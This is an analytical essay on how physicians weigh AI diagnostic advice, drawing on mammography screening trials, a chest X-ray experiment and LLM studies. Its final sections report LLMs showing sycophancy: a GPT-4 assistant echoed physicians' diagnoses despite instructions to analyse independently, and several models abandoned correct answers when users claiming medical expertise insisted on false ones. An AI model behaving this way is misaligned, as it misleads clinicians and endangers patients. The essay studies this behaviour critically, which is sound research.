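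There is little evidence from real clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial with real patients that compared physicians' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help. A classification program could barely distinguish the two sets of notes, and there were no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is reasonable evidence that physicians weren't copying the chatbot's text wholesale. It is less informative about the consultations in which the chatbot was wrong, because a few adopted errors would hardly affect a comparison of all the notes.

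## How often physicians reject correct advice from an AI

Breast screening offers some of the best evidence on physicians rejecting correct AI advice, because several programmes have recorded what radiologists did with an AI's flags on ordinary screening mammograms. Nobody planted the AI's mistakes, and cancer was as rare as it usually is in screening. One trial also recorded the source of each flag, so its researchers could compare how radiologists treat flags from an AI and from a colleague.

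### Double reading and the consensus discussion

In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, because each misses cancers that the other would catch. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) explain in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* that radiologists in Germany read the images independently. If either is suspicious, both discuss the case with a head radiologist at a consensus conference, and they recall the woman only if they still find the case suspicious. British centres call such a discussion arbitration. At Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm, however, the second radiologist can see the first one's decision, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*.

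Among the 461,818 women in the German study, 54,337 examinations went to a conference because of a suspicious finding and 19,330 led to a recall, so the radiologists dismissed the suspicion in 64% of the examinations they discussed. A high rejection rate for an AI's flags therefore doesn't by itself show prejudice against the AI.

### A colleague's flag and an AI's flag

The ScreenTrustCAD trial added an AI as a third reader of mammograms at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) first reported the trial. Two radiologists and the AI each read the mammograms of 54,991 women, and if any of the three flagged an examination, it went to a consensus discussion. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025) sorted the 5,489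 flagged examinations by which readers had flagged them.

| Who flagged the examination | Flagged | Recalled | Cancers among those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |
| One radiologist alone | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25%) |
| AI and both radiologists | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34.2%) |

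For every 1,000 examinations that only the AI flagged, the panel recalled about 46 women and found about 10 cancers, compared with about 142 recalls and about five cancers for every 1,000 that only one radiologist flagged.

Some reporters took this as proof of distrust. Murphy, in *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling*, wrote that radiologists were up to three times more likely to trust a human opinion than the AI's. But a panel that ignored who had raised the flag could produce the same figures. Suppose the AI's flags were 86 scans with a conspicuous mass and 1,800 with a faint speck that is almost never cancer. The panel would rightly recall few of these women, and many of those it recalled would have cancer. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the Swedish researchers acknowledge that the signs the AI picks up may be less obvious to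 a radiologist.

The women whose flags the panel dismissed had no further tests, so it isn't yet known how many of the other 1,800 AI-only flags were correct. The researchers plan to count the cancers that appeared in these women later. Until then, the 22% applies only to the flags that the panel found convincing.

The evidence is firmer for scans on which the AI found nothing, because the women recalled against its reading did have tests. The panel recalled 623 women whom one or both radiologists had flagged and the AI had not. Of these, 18 had cancer. That is about 34 false alarms for each cancer, compared with 3.5 when the AI alone had flagged the scan. If a missed cancer is 30 times as bad as a needless recall, as in the earlier example, the 623 recalls did slightly more harm than good. The panel could probably have spared many of these women a recall by giving more weight to the AI's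 negative reading.

### Warnings and all-clears in Germany

The German study, PRAIM, tracked disagreements in both directions. It ran at 12 screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023, and 119 radiologists chose for each scan whether to use viewing software with an AI called Vara MG. The AI group was the 260,739 women whose scans at least one radiologist read with this software.

The software tagged scans as normal when the AI classified them as normal with high confidence, and left uncertain scans untagged. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it displayed a warning and marked the suspicious area only if the radiologist had finished reading the scan and called it normal. She could then accept or reject the warning. Every warning was therefore a disagreement with a judgment she had already made.

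Radiologists saw warnings in 2,233 examinations and accepted 1,077 of them (48%). The consensus conferences then recalled 541 women, about half of the accepted cases. Of these women, 204 (38%) had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all women recalled in the AI group.

For every 1,000 German warnings, there were about 242 recalls and 91 cancers, far more than for the AI-only flags in Stockholm. The German warnings were rarer, at about nine per 1,000 women compared with 34 in Stockholm, so each one was probably stronger evidence. Both radiologists in Stockholm had also already called the scan normal, whereas the German warning contradicted only one radiologist, and the other might already have been suspicious.

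For that reason, Eisemann and colleagues may go too far when they write that radiologists would otherwise have missed all 204 cancers. Some of the benefit is also uncertain, because 61 of the 204 were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that are confined to the milk ducts and may never become dangerous. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected warnings were correct, but the researchers expect follow-up over two to three years to help answer that.

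The AI also tagged 154,891 examinations in this group as normal. Radiologists sent 8,032 of these to a consensus conference, though not all of those decisions were overrides, because radiologists using the ordinary software hadn't seen the tag. They recalled 1,905 women and found 20 cancers. That is about 400 conference discussions and 94 needless recalls per cancer found, compared with fewer than two needless recalls per cancer for the accepted warnings.

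A calculation by Eisemann and colleagues is good evidence for letting the AI's answer stand when it is confident that a routine scan is normal. If no radiologist had read the scans the AI had tagged as normal, the programme would have had 57% fewer scans to read, and its recall rate would have been 15% lower than for women screened without AI. It would still have found 16.7% more cancers than screening without AI, compared with 17.6% more when radiologists read everything.

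Still, 20 women had their cancers diagnosed because a radiologist disagreed with the AI. The overrides also caused 1,885 false alarms, so on these figures they were worthwhile only if a missed cancer is more than 94 times as bad as a needless recall. That ratio is less extreme than it sounds, because only 82 of the 1,905 women had a biopsy. For the rest, doctors settled the question with further images or examinations.

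The tag may also have made radiologists less vigilant, in which case they could have caught more than 20 cancers without it. In the control group, the AI sorted the scans in the same way, but radiologists did not see the results while reading. They found 25 cancers among 107,164 scans that the AI had classed as normal. At that rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found about 36. The numbers are small and the groups were not randomized, so the gap could be due to chance or to differences between the radiologists. But it is also what we would expect if some radiologists looked less carefully at scans tagged "normal".

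Some cancers are also more urgent than others. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, studied 15,356 women at another German screening unit, with a different AI. The AI missed 13 cancers that radiologists caught, and four of them were triple-negative, an aggressive type. It caught ten that both radiologists had missed. Nine of those were invasive, and all nine were of a type that tends to grow slowly. With so few cases, this difference may not hold elsewhere, but a programme that only counts cancers could undervalue the ones its radiologists find.

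### Cancers that readers dismissed

To find out how often radiologists reject correct AI flags, researchers need to know what later happened to the women screened. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) used old mammograms from two London screening centres, 45,602 after exclusions, with 39 months of follow-up. The researchers replaced the second human reader with a Google AI and asked 22 radiologists and specialist radiographers, working in pairs, to arbitrate as they would in the clinic, though their decisions affected no patients.

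The pairs overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer. The original screening had found 13 of these cancers. Another 28 were interval cancers, which cause symptoms after a normal screen, and the next screening round found the other 52 three years later.

The paper's figures give a rough estimate of the rejection rate. The original screening had missed cancers in 371 women, and the AI marked something on the scans of about 28% of them, or about 105. The pairs overruled 80 of those flags (76%) and 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false alarms (74%). So they rejected correct advice about as often as wrong advice on the cancers where the AI had most to add. They overruled only about 4% of the AI's correct flags on cancers that the original readers had found.

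As a result, the AI's advantage almost disappeared. Before arbitration, the AI or the first reader had flagged about a third of the interval and next-round cancers, compared with about 14% for two human readers. After arbitration, the shares fell to about 8% with the AI and 6% with two human readers. But the arbitrators also cut the number of healthy women facing recall in the AI arm from about 5,300 to 1,400.

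The 76% overstates the readers' error, because the AI often marked the wrong place in women who did have cancer. The researchers knew the location of the cancer for 84 of the 93 women, and this happened in 36 of them. Readers who saw harmless tissue at the mark judged it correctly, even though the woman had cancer elsewhere in the breast. In another 20, the AI marked the tumour but also areas without one, which may have made all its marks look unreliable. Some next-round cancers may also have been too small at the time for further tests to confirm.

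The readers could sometimes compare a mammogram with earlier ones, which the AI did not analyse. Three quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms on file, compared with about half of all the women whose cases went to arbitration in the AI arm. A patch that hasn't changed for three years is less likely to be cancer, so comparing scans is normally good practice, but here it may have led readers to dismiss some slow-growing tumours. The AI also gave no reason for its marks and no score for how suspicious each one was, so a reader who saw nothing at a mark had little other information for judging it.

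### Blood clots in hospitalized children

Physicians may be warier of advice to give a drug that can cause harm than of advice to recall a patient after screening, which leads only to more tests. A trial at Vanderbilt University's children's hospital in Nashville illustrates this. In *Model-Guided Decision-Making for Thromboprophylaxis and Hospital-Acquired Thromboembolic Events Among Hospitalized Children*, Walker, French and colleagues (2023) tested a statistical model that estimates a young patient's risk of developing a blood clot in hospital. The trial randomly assigned half of 17,427 hospital stays to use the model.

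The model recalculated each patient's risk every day from the electronic record. On weekdays, a haematologist (a specialist in blood disorders) reviewed patients in the intervention group whose risk was 2.5% or more. If nothing in the record ruled out anticoagulants, she recommended them to the patient's doctors in person or by telephone. The doctors did not see the risk score.

Walker, French and colleagues (2022), in *Use of a real-time risk-prediction model to identify pediatric patients at risk*, explain that similar studies in adults had used on-screen alerts. Paediatricians told the researchers beforehand that they expected doctors not to act on such advice without first consulting a haematologist, so the researchers had a haematologist call in person. Doctors still followed only 74 of 287 recommendations (25.8%). Aversion to algorithms can't be the whole explanation, since a human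 specialist had checked the advice and delivered it.

Some doctors replied that the child was about to go home, or that they would probably remove the child's central line, a tube into a large vein that makes clots more likely, within a day. These cases are a milder version of Meehl's broken leg, because the doctor knew something about the next 24 hours that was not in the model's data. In other cases, another specialist advised against the drug. Several teams were worried about bleeding.

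Their worry had some basis. In the control group, 50 of the 932 high-risk patients (5.4%) developed a clot, so about 95 in 100 would take the drug without needing it. If the drug halved the risk, doctors would have to treat about 37 patients to prevent one clot. Of the 74 treated patients, three had minor bleeding and none had major bleeding. But in a group this small, the true rate of major bleeding could still be as high as 4%, which would mean one or two major bleeds for each clot prevented. Walker and colleagues cite earlier studies suggesting that the real risk is much lower. Doctors have still not agreed on when children should receive these drugs, according to *Prediction models for venous thromboembolism in pediatric patients*, the protocol for a review of such models.

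Using the model did not reduce clots. There were 77 in the intervention group and 58 in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. Walker and colleagues think this was mainly because doctors rejected so much of the advice, but their figures make that doubtful. Only nine of the 77 clots occurred in patients whose doctors had rejected a recommendation. If the drug had prevented all nine, the intervention group would still have had 68, ten more than the control group.

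A larger problem was that many high-risk patients never got a recommendation, so they would not have benefited even if physicians had followed all the advice. These patients accounted for 55 of the clots. The haematologists did not review patients at weekends or on holidays, and they judged anticoagulants unsuitable for many of those they did review.

### False alarms and the time they take

Physicians may also reject correct advice because so much of the advice they see is wrong. In Stockholm, only about one in 99 flags raised by the AI alone led to a known cancer. In the London study, the AI raised about 30 false alarms for every cancer it flagged that the original screening had missed. A radiologist who dismisses such flags is usually right, so she may learn to dismiss them too quickly. Automation neglect may also contribute, but a high rejection rate alone doesn't prove it.

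Each flag takes time to check, whether or not it is right. At Lehnen's screening unit, adding the AI as a third reader raised the number of cases for the consensus conference from 1,403 to 2,264. Those 861 extra discussions led to 149 more recalls and the detection of the ten cancers that both radiologists had missed. In London, where the AI replaced a reader, arbitrations more than doubled at one centre and rose by 22% at the other. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would still fall by 36% and 44% at the two centres, because each scan needed one fewer human reading. But this saving may not help the arbitrators if other staff do the first readings. None of these studies measured whether busier panels rejected more correct flags.

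Accepting more of the AI's flags might not find many more cancers. For every 1,000 women whom only the AI had flagged, the panel at Lehnen's unit recalled about 173 and found about 12 cancers, compared with about 46 and 10 in Stockholm. The comparison is rough because the two programmes used different software and screened different women, but it suggests that if the Stockholm panel had recalled women as readily, most of the extra women recalled would have had a false alarm.

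A hospital can also reduce rejections by having the AI warn only when it is more certain, as in PRAIM. But like selective prediction, this withholds some correct advice, and a cancer that the AI no longer flags won't appear in any count of rejected advice.

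## Whether a physician's confidence shows who is right

A radiologist who feels sure that a patch the AI marked is harmless will probably keep her answer, and one who feels unsure will probably accept the AI's. That would be a sensible way to settle disagreements if physicians felt surer when they were right.

A physician's stated confidence can be accurate on average and still be useless for deciding whether to trust her or the AI in a given case. Suppose two radiologists are each right in 80% of cases. One says she is 80% sure every time. The other says she is 95% sure in half of her cases and 65% sure in the rest, and she is right at those rates. Both are well calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence matches how often they are right. But only the second radiologist's confidence helps a hospital decide which of her answers to trust over the AI's.

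### How closely confidence follows accuracy

In an experiment published in 2013, 118 American physicians diagnosed written cases. They got 55.3% of the easier cases right and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. They asked for fewer additional tests when they were more confident, so misplaced confidence could keep a physician from finding a mistake.

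The link between confidence and accuracy was similarly weak among trainees. The medical interns in *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* diagnosed 65% of easy cases and 40% of difficult ones correctly. Differences in confidence accounted for 18% of the variation in accuracy between interns on easy cases and 2% on difficult ones. Feedback strengthened the link on easy cases but not on difficult ones. Among the internal medicine residents in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, confidence accounted for 3% of the variation in accuracy. Residents wanted to consult other resources for 59% of the diagnoses they got right and 68% of those they got wrong, a difference that could be due to chance.

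These percentages show that the more confident trainees were barely more accurate than the less confident ones. They don't show whether each trainee felt more confident about the cases she got right. The residents did find those cases less complex and put less effort into them, so a physician's sense that a case is hard may still be a useful warning.

Confidence was more informative in *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience*, a European study of suspicious marks on the face. When participants were highly confident, they were right about 76% to 80% of the time, whatever their level of experience.

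*Confidence and certainty in medical diagnoses within acute healthcare* (2026), a review of earlier research, also reports that some factors change a physician's confidence without changing her accuracy. Disagreement from the AI may be one of them, since it seems to have made participants in Schlicker's heart-sound experiment doubt themselves. A hospital that wanted to use physicians' confidence would therefore have to record it before showing them the AI's answer.

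Interpreting physicians' confidence also requires asking what they are confident about. *My confidence in the diagnosis is low* (2026) distinguishes confidence in a diagnosis from confidence in the approach to reaching it. A physician may doubt that her patient has pneumonia and still be sure which test to order next.

### How sure is sure enough

Suppose a physician is right on 78% of the yes-or-no questions where she feels sure, an AI is right on 90% of the same questions, and their errors are unrelated. In 1,000 such cases, only the physician is right in 78 and only the AI is right in 198. So when they disagree, she is right 28% of the time, even though she feels sure in every case.

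If the AI were right in only 60% of those cases, she would be right in about 70% of the disagreements. Her confidence can't settle a disagreement by itself, because its value depends on how accurate the AI is on the same kind of case. Many AI systems give a probability with each answer, which is some indication of that accuracy.

### An experiment with 227 radiologists

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, 2026) reports the largest experiment to measure both the radiologists' and the AI's probabilities. It tested 227 professional radiologists on chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. For each possible finding, the radiologists moved a slider to show how likely they thought it was, and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

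The researchers independently varied whether radiologists saw the AI's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's history, which included vital signs, laboratory results and the treating doctor's notes. Every radiologist saw the X-ray in all four resulting conditions. The AI, a 2019 model called CheXpert, used only the image.

The experiment had three versions:

- 159 radiologists each read 60 patients, 15 in each condition, and never saw the same patient twice.
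- 33 radiologists in Vietnam read 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient.
- 35 radiologists read 50 patients without AI and then read the same patients with it.

The first version avoids any effect of memory. The other two let researchers directly compare the same radiologist's answers about the same patient with and without AI.

Many findings on a chest X-ray have no definitive test, and doctors usually order tests only for patients they already suspect of having a disease. The researchers therefore used a panel of five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai in New York as the reference standard. The radiologists read every X-ray with the patient's history, and a finding counted as present if their average estimate of its probability was above 50%. The main results cover two broad findings: airspace opacity, a cloudy area in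 the lung, and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

By this standard, the AI was better than 78% of the radiologists at ranking patients who had a finding above those who didn't. Radiologists who saw the AI's probabilities moved their own estimates about 18% closer to them. But on average their estimates came no closer to the panel's answer, and they took about 4% longer. Seeing the patient's history brought their estimates 4% closer to the panel's answer.

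Lack of effort probably doesn't explain the result. The participants were about as accurate as the radiologists who originally read the same X-rays at Stanford, and offering some of them a $120 bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

The choice of reference standard matters more. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the panel with the average answer of other participants who had seen the history, the AI was better than only 43% of the radiologists. When they used the average answer of participants who had seen only the X-ray, AI help made radiologists significantly worse, and the benefit of the history disappeared. The history may have seemed to help partly because the panel had read it too. AI help produced at most a slight average gain under any of the standards.

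### When radiologists were sure and when they were not

The average combines gains in some cases with losses in others. An early version of the paper, quoted in DHInsights' *Does AI matter if human clinicians ignore it?* (2023), reported that AI help improved diagnoses when radiologists were uncertain and worsened them when radiologists were certain. The study had 180 participants.

The result is still in the August 2026 version, but the detailed results are narrower than that summary. AI help made radiologists more accurate when their unaided probability estimate was in the middle of the scale, but less accurate when they had been highly confident that a finding was absent. The paper doesn't report the same harm for radiologists who were confident that a finding was present.

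Part of this pattern could appear even if the AI had no effect, so it is weaker evidence than it seems for a rule that physicians should follow the AI when unsure and otherwise keep their own answer. A radiologist who reads a healthy patient's X-ray twice without AI might put the chance of disease at 5% the first time and 12% the second. If researchers select cases with very low first answers, most of those answers will be right, and the second answers will tend to be slightly worse. The reverse happens in the middle of the scale. A first answer of 50% is as far from "present" as from "absent", so a second reading will usually be better if the radiologist has any skill.

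Sorting the cases by the AI's confidence avoids this problem, because the AI's probability doesn't change between readings. AI help again had opposite effects, making radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident that a finding was absent and less accurate when its probability was in the middle of the scale. The evidence therefore better supports using the AI's confidence than the radiologist's to predict when the AI's advice will help.

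In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), Daniel Martin, an economist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, used the same data to ask whether radiologists with well-calibrated confidence benefit more from AI. Martin measured calibration as the gap between a radiologist's average confidence and her accuracy across 15 findings. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better, a typical difference between radiologists, gained about 0.5 percentage points more from AI.

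That difference is small, but the average gain was also only about 0.5 points, from 90.1% to 90.6%. The association was not statistically significant in two of the three versions of the experiment taken alone, or when radiologists had the patient's history, as they normally would. The radiologist who says she is 80% sure every time would also get a perfect score on Martin's measure, so it can't show whether she is more confident when she is right.

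### Counting the same evidence twice

Agarwal and colleagues explain the harm from uncertain AI predictions by comparing how radiologists combined the two sources of evidence with how they should have. The correct method uses odds, so a probability of 20% becomes odds of 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of new evidence. It is how many times more probable the evidence is if the patient has the disease than if she doesn't. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds.

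Suppose a physician puts the chance of pneumonia at 20%, and the AI's output has a likelihood ratio of 16. If the AI's evidence is independent of hers, her odds go from 1 to 4 to 4 to 1, so she should raise her estimate to 80%.

The AI and the physician have looked at the same X-ray. If both are reacting to the same shadow, her 20% estimate already includes some of the AI's evidence. Suppose it includes half of that evidence, measured on a logarithmic scale. The AI's likelihood ratio then falls from 16 to its square root, 4. Multiplying her original odds of 1 to 4 by 4 gives even odds, so the right estimate is 50%. Moving to 80% would apply the full ratio of 16 and count the shared evidence twice.

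The researchers fitted several models to the answers of the 68 radiologists who had read the same patients with and without AI. The best one assumed that they treated the AI's evidence as if it were entirely independent of their own, an error the paper calls signal dependence neglect. It also found that they gave that evidence too little weight:

new odds = (own odds)^0.88 × (AI's likelihood ratio)^0.26

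If the radiologist weighted independent evidence perfectly, both exponents would be 1. The exponent on the AI's ratio is lower than the one on the radiologist's own odds, which the paper calls automation neglect.

In the pneumonia example, this formula raises the physician's estimate from 20% to about 38%. She counts the shadow twice but discounts the AI so heavily that she still falls short of 50%. If the AI has seen nothing that she hasn't, she should stay at 20%, but the formula still raises her estimate to about 38%.

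Underweighting alone can't explain the harm. A physician who only underweights the AI moves in the right direction but not far enough. If she changes her decision, she changes it to the one the evidence supports, so the AI may help her less than it should but can't make her worse off. Double counting, however, can push her too far or even in the wrong direction.

Radiologists can adjust their estimates in the wrong direction because an uncertain AI prediction can look more alarming than it should. The panel found the two main conditions in about 15% of readings. An AI probability of 30% is double that, so taken alone, it suggests disease. But it may be mildly reassuring to a radiologist who has already noticed a worrying shadow, because she might have expected a higher figure if the shadow were really disease. In the experiment, when the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists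 raised their estimates on average, while the correct method would have lowered them.

Agarwal and colleagues sorted the radiologists' assessments by comparing what the AI's evidence would suggest at face value with what it should have added to the radiologist's own evidence. Without AI, the radiologist's probability differed from the panel's answer by about 23 points on average. The last column of the table shows how much that difference changed with AI.

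| AI's evidence at face value | Share of assessments | Change in error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too strong | 25.1% | 9.5 points smaller |
| Right direction, too strong | 52.4% | 3.2 points larger |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | 4.2 points larger |

The average effect is close to zero because a large gain in a quarter of the assessments almost exactly offsets smaller losses in the rest. The sorting depends partly on the radiologists' unaided answers, so it may exaggerate the contrast between these two groups for the same reason as the comparison of sure and unsure radiologists.

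The evidence for double counting is stronger than the evidence for underweighting. When the researchers first corrected each radiologist's unaided probabilities for habitual over- or underconfidence, double counting still fitted the data best, but the underweighting almost disappeared, with exponents of 0.64 for the radiologist's own evidence and 0.60 for the AI's. With those exponents, the physician in the example would end up at about 68%, above the correct answer of 50%, not below it. So it is unclear whether radiologists distrust the AI or just use the probability scale differently from it.

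### Giving each case to one side

If radiologists combine the evidence badly, a hospital could stop asking them to do so. Agarwal and colleagues calculated whether the AI alone, the radiologist alone, or the radiologist with the AI's help would be best at each level of the AI's probability.

It was seldom worth having a radiologist and the AI work together. When the AI was confident that a finding was absent, seeing its prediction made radiologists more accurate, but the AI alone was more accurate still. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists did better than the AI, and they did better without seeing its prediction. Assistance did not save time either.

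For airspace opacity, the allocation with the fewest harmful errors gave about half of the cases to the AI and the rest to radiologists, who mostly read them without AI. Compared with having a radiologist read everything, this reduced the harm from errors and saved $4.90 of the roughly $10 that each reading costs. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, the best policy would give them the AI's prediction in most cases, at least where a missed finding does serious harm. Separating the two works better because radiologists make mistakes in combining the evidence, so training that corrected those mistakes would weaken the case for it.

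The calculation also depends on how bad each kind of error is. The researchers inferred from the radiologists' recommendations that they typically treated a false alarm as about half as bad as a missed finding. Cancer screening might need a very different ratio. If a miss were 30 times as bad as a false alarm, as in the earlier example, a hospital would have to be more cautious about letting the AI clear patients on its own.

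Allocating cases by the AI's probability also leaves out what only the physician knows. The AI in this experiment had no access to the patient's history, so it could clear an X-ray with high confidence even when the patient's symptoms called for a closer look. As in Meehl's broken leg example, the AI lacks a fact that should change the prediction, but here no physician would see the case and notice it. A hospital could have someone check the history before the AI clears a scan, but that would use up some of the time saved.

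Radiologists may also read differently once they know how the hospital allocates cases. If they receive only the X-rays on which the AI was uncertain, they know each one is difficult even though the prediction is hidden. The clinicians in Jabbour's experiment seem to have drawn the wrong conclusion from what an AI did not show them. Agarwal and colleagues leave the question of how knowing the allocation affects reading to later work.

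### A contradiction without a method for using it

Allocation avoids disagreements, but some of the AI's value comes from them. *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions* (Marwaha, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that an AI can outperform physicians only if it sometimes contradicts them. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the AI's whole advantage came from the disagreements, where it was right in 80 cases and the physician in 40.

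They argue that physicians don't know what to do with information that conflicts with their beliefs, even when it would lead them to the right answer. They conclude that an AI must not only give accurate advice but also change the minds of physicians who are wrong.

The arithmetic is sound, but an AI that is simply more persuasive would also change physicians' minds in the 40 cases where they were right. Physicians need a way to tell those cases from the ones where they were wrong, and Marwaha and colleagues suggest that structured protocols for working with the AI could help.

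To avoid the double-counting error, such a protocol might have the physician check whether the AI has found something new or is responding to something the physician has already considered. If the radiologist had overlooked the marked patch, the mark is new evidence and she should give it nearly its full weight. If she had already examined the patch and judged it harmless, her estimate already includes part of the mark's weight. This check is only a rough guide, because the AI may have detected a feature she missed when she examined the patch.

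Software could also combine the two judgments. The radiologist would enter her own probability before seeing the AI's, and a formula based on past cases would merge them, allowing for their overlap. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this could work somewhat better than the AI alone. Given one patient with a finding and one without, the AI assigns the higher probability to the patient with the finding 85% of the time, and the formula would do so 88% of the time. The radiologist's confidence would count without deciding the case, and its weight would depend on how reliable it has been in her past cases.

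The formula's weakness is that a radiologist might not report her probability honestly. If she thinks the formula gives the AI too much weight, she could enter 1% when she believes 10%, to make sure her own view prevails. The researchers didn't test how radiologists would behave under such a system.

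## Whether the AI keeps its own view once it knows the physician's

A formula that merges two judgments works best if neither has influenced the other. The AI that marks a mammogram has no information about the radiologist's opinion. An LLM often has this information, because a physician may mention her own diagnosis in her question. The LLM's answer may then move towards her diagnosis. Researchers call this sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy.

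### How much an agreement is worth

Suppose a physician is 70% sure of a diagnosis and describes the case to an AI without revealing her view. The AI names the same diagnosis 80% of the time when she is right and 10% of the time when she is wrong, so agreement is eight times as likely when she is right. If the AI agrees, her odds of being right rise from 7:3 to 56:3, and she can be about 95% sure.

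Now suppose she states her diagnosis first, and the AI gives way in half of the cases where it would have named something else. It then agrees 90% of the time when she is right and 55% of the time when she is wrong. Agreement is only about 1.6 times as likely when she is right as when she is wrong, so if the AI agrees, she should be about 79% sure. If she doesn't realise that the AI is giving way, she will still think she can be 95% sure.

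When this AI disagrees with the physician, its disagreement is as strong a sign that she is wrong as it was before. It disagrees in 10% of the cases where she is right and 45% of those where she is wrong, the same ratio as the original 20% and 90%. But she now gets half as many warnings about her mistakes, and she can't tell which of the AI's agreements replaced the missing ones.

### A trial of who goes first

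*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested both orders on 70 US physicians, nearly all of them in internal medicine. They had an hour to work through up to six vignettes with a customised version of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. One group of 27 pasted in the case and saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, using conventional resources such as Google and medical reference works. They then pasted the case and their answers into the AI, read its reply and could revise. Both groups could also see a summary in which the AI compared the two sets of diagnoses and criticised each one.

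Graders who didn't know which group an answer came from scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps. Scores averaged 85% when the AI went first, 82% when the physician did, and 75% with conventional resources alone. The estimated gains over conventional resources were 9.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 15) and 6.8 points (4.0 to 9.6), respectively. The 75% is from the first answers of the 43 physicians who went first, not a separate group, so some of that group's gain may come from taking a second look at the case.

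The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance, and the researchers had designed the trial to detect a difference of ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). Those who answered first improved on that part in 52 cases after reading the AI's reply and got worse in 12.

During the sessions, a researcher noticed that the AI's analysis, which was meant to be independent, seemed to follow the physician's. The team then compared 58 of the AI's analyses, 29 from each group, with the initial answers of physicians who had gone first. The AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had seen those answers, and in 3% when it had analysed the same vignettes without seeing them. For the recommended next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

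The AI may have repeated the physician's diagnoses because the prompt asked it to combine the two views. But the prompt also told it to complete its own analysis before considering her answers, and the researchers counted the overlap in that analysis, not in the summary, so the AI seems to have broken an instruction. Still, an LLM works from its whole prompt at once, and it may have listed her diagnoses early because it would have to comment on them later. Researchers could test this by asking for a second opinion with no synthesis to follow.

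The sample was small, but the gap between 14 of 29 cases and one of 29 is too large to put down to chance. A bigger limitation is that all 58 cases came from two vignettes, so the AI might copy less on others. Some of the physicians' diagnoses were presumably good, so overlap isn't necessarily an error, and the analysis doesn't show whether the AI dropped a correct diagnosis to make room for them. Overlap does suggest that the physician got fewer new ideas. The AI's list had five places, so if three went to her own diagnoses, only two were left for anything she hadn't considered.

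Among physicians who answered first, 97% agreed that seeing the AI's recommendations made them more confident in their list of diagnoses. Some of that confidence may have come from seeing the AI repeat their own diagnoses. Bihorac would want to know how a second opinion was formed before being reassured by it. A physician can avoid the problem by writing down her answer and showing it to the AI only after the AI has given its own.

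### When the user claims to be a doctor

The physicians in that trial mostly just stated their views. In other experiments, researchers scripted a user who insisted on something false, and some also varied who the user claimed to be.

Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight models, which hospitals can download and run, on 500 medical questions in *Why LLMs Give In*. When a model answered correctly, the user challenged it with a false claim. The models gave up the correct answer in 5.1% of trials when the user was a layperson, 5.8% for a nurse, about 8% for a medical student and 9.0% for a physician. With physicians, the rate ranged from 0.5% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 20.8% for a version of DeepSeek-R1. GPT-OSS-120B also judged all the answers, which could have biased the results in its favour, but its verdicts closely matched those of two human raters.

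Fake evidence made the challenge less persuasive. Averaged over all four roles, models gave up 8.7% of correct answers when the user cited nothing, 6.6% when the user cited a fake article and 5.7% when the user cited fake guidelines. A citation may have given the models something to check. When the false claim was part of the opening question, fake evidence made it more persuasive.

Some extra deference to physicians could be reasonable, because a physician who contradicts the AI is more likely to be right than a layperson who does. But an experiment in *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (Christophe, Abdul and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on this defence. The researchers added a wrong suggestion to questions in the style of US medical licensing exams. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost.

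| Model | "I think the correct answer is..." | The same, after "I am a Medical Expert" |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 4.2 | 19.8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 7.5 | 19.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.9 | 11.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 2.4 | 10.9 |
| GPT-4o | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.3 | 1.6 |

The figure for GPT-5.2 is uncertain, because elsewhere the paper describes that model as barely affected by the claim of expertise.

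The researchers then moved the claim of expertise out of the user's message, leaving only the plain suggestion there, and told the model in its standing instructions that it was assisting a medical expert. The leading models now lost much less accuracy, although the user's stated expertise hadn't changed. If the models had been treating expertise as evidence, the claim's location shouldn't have mattered.

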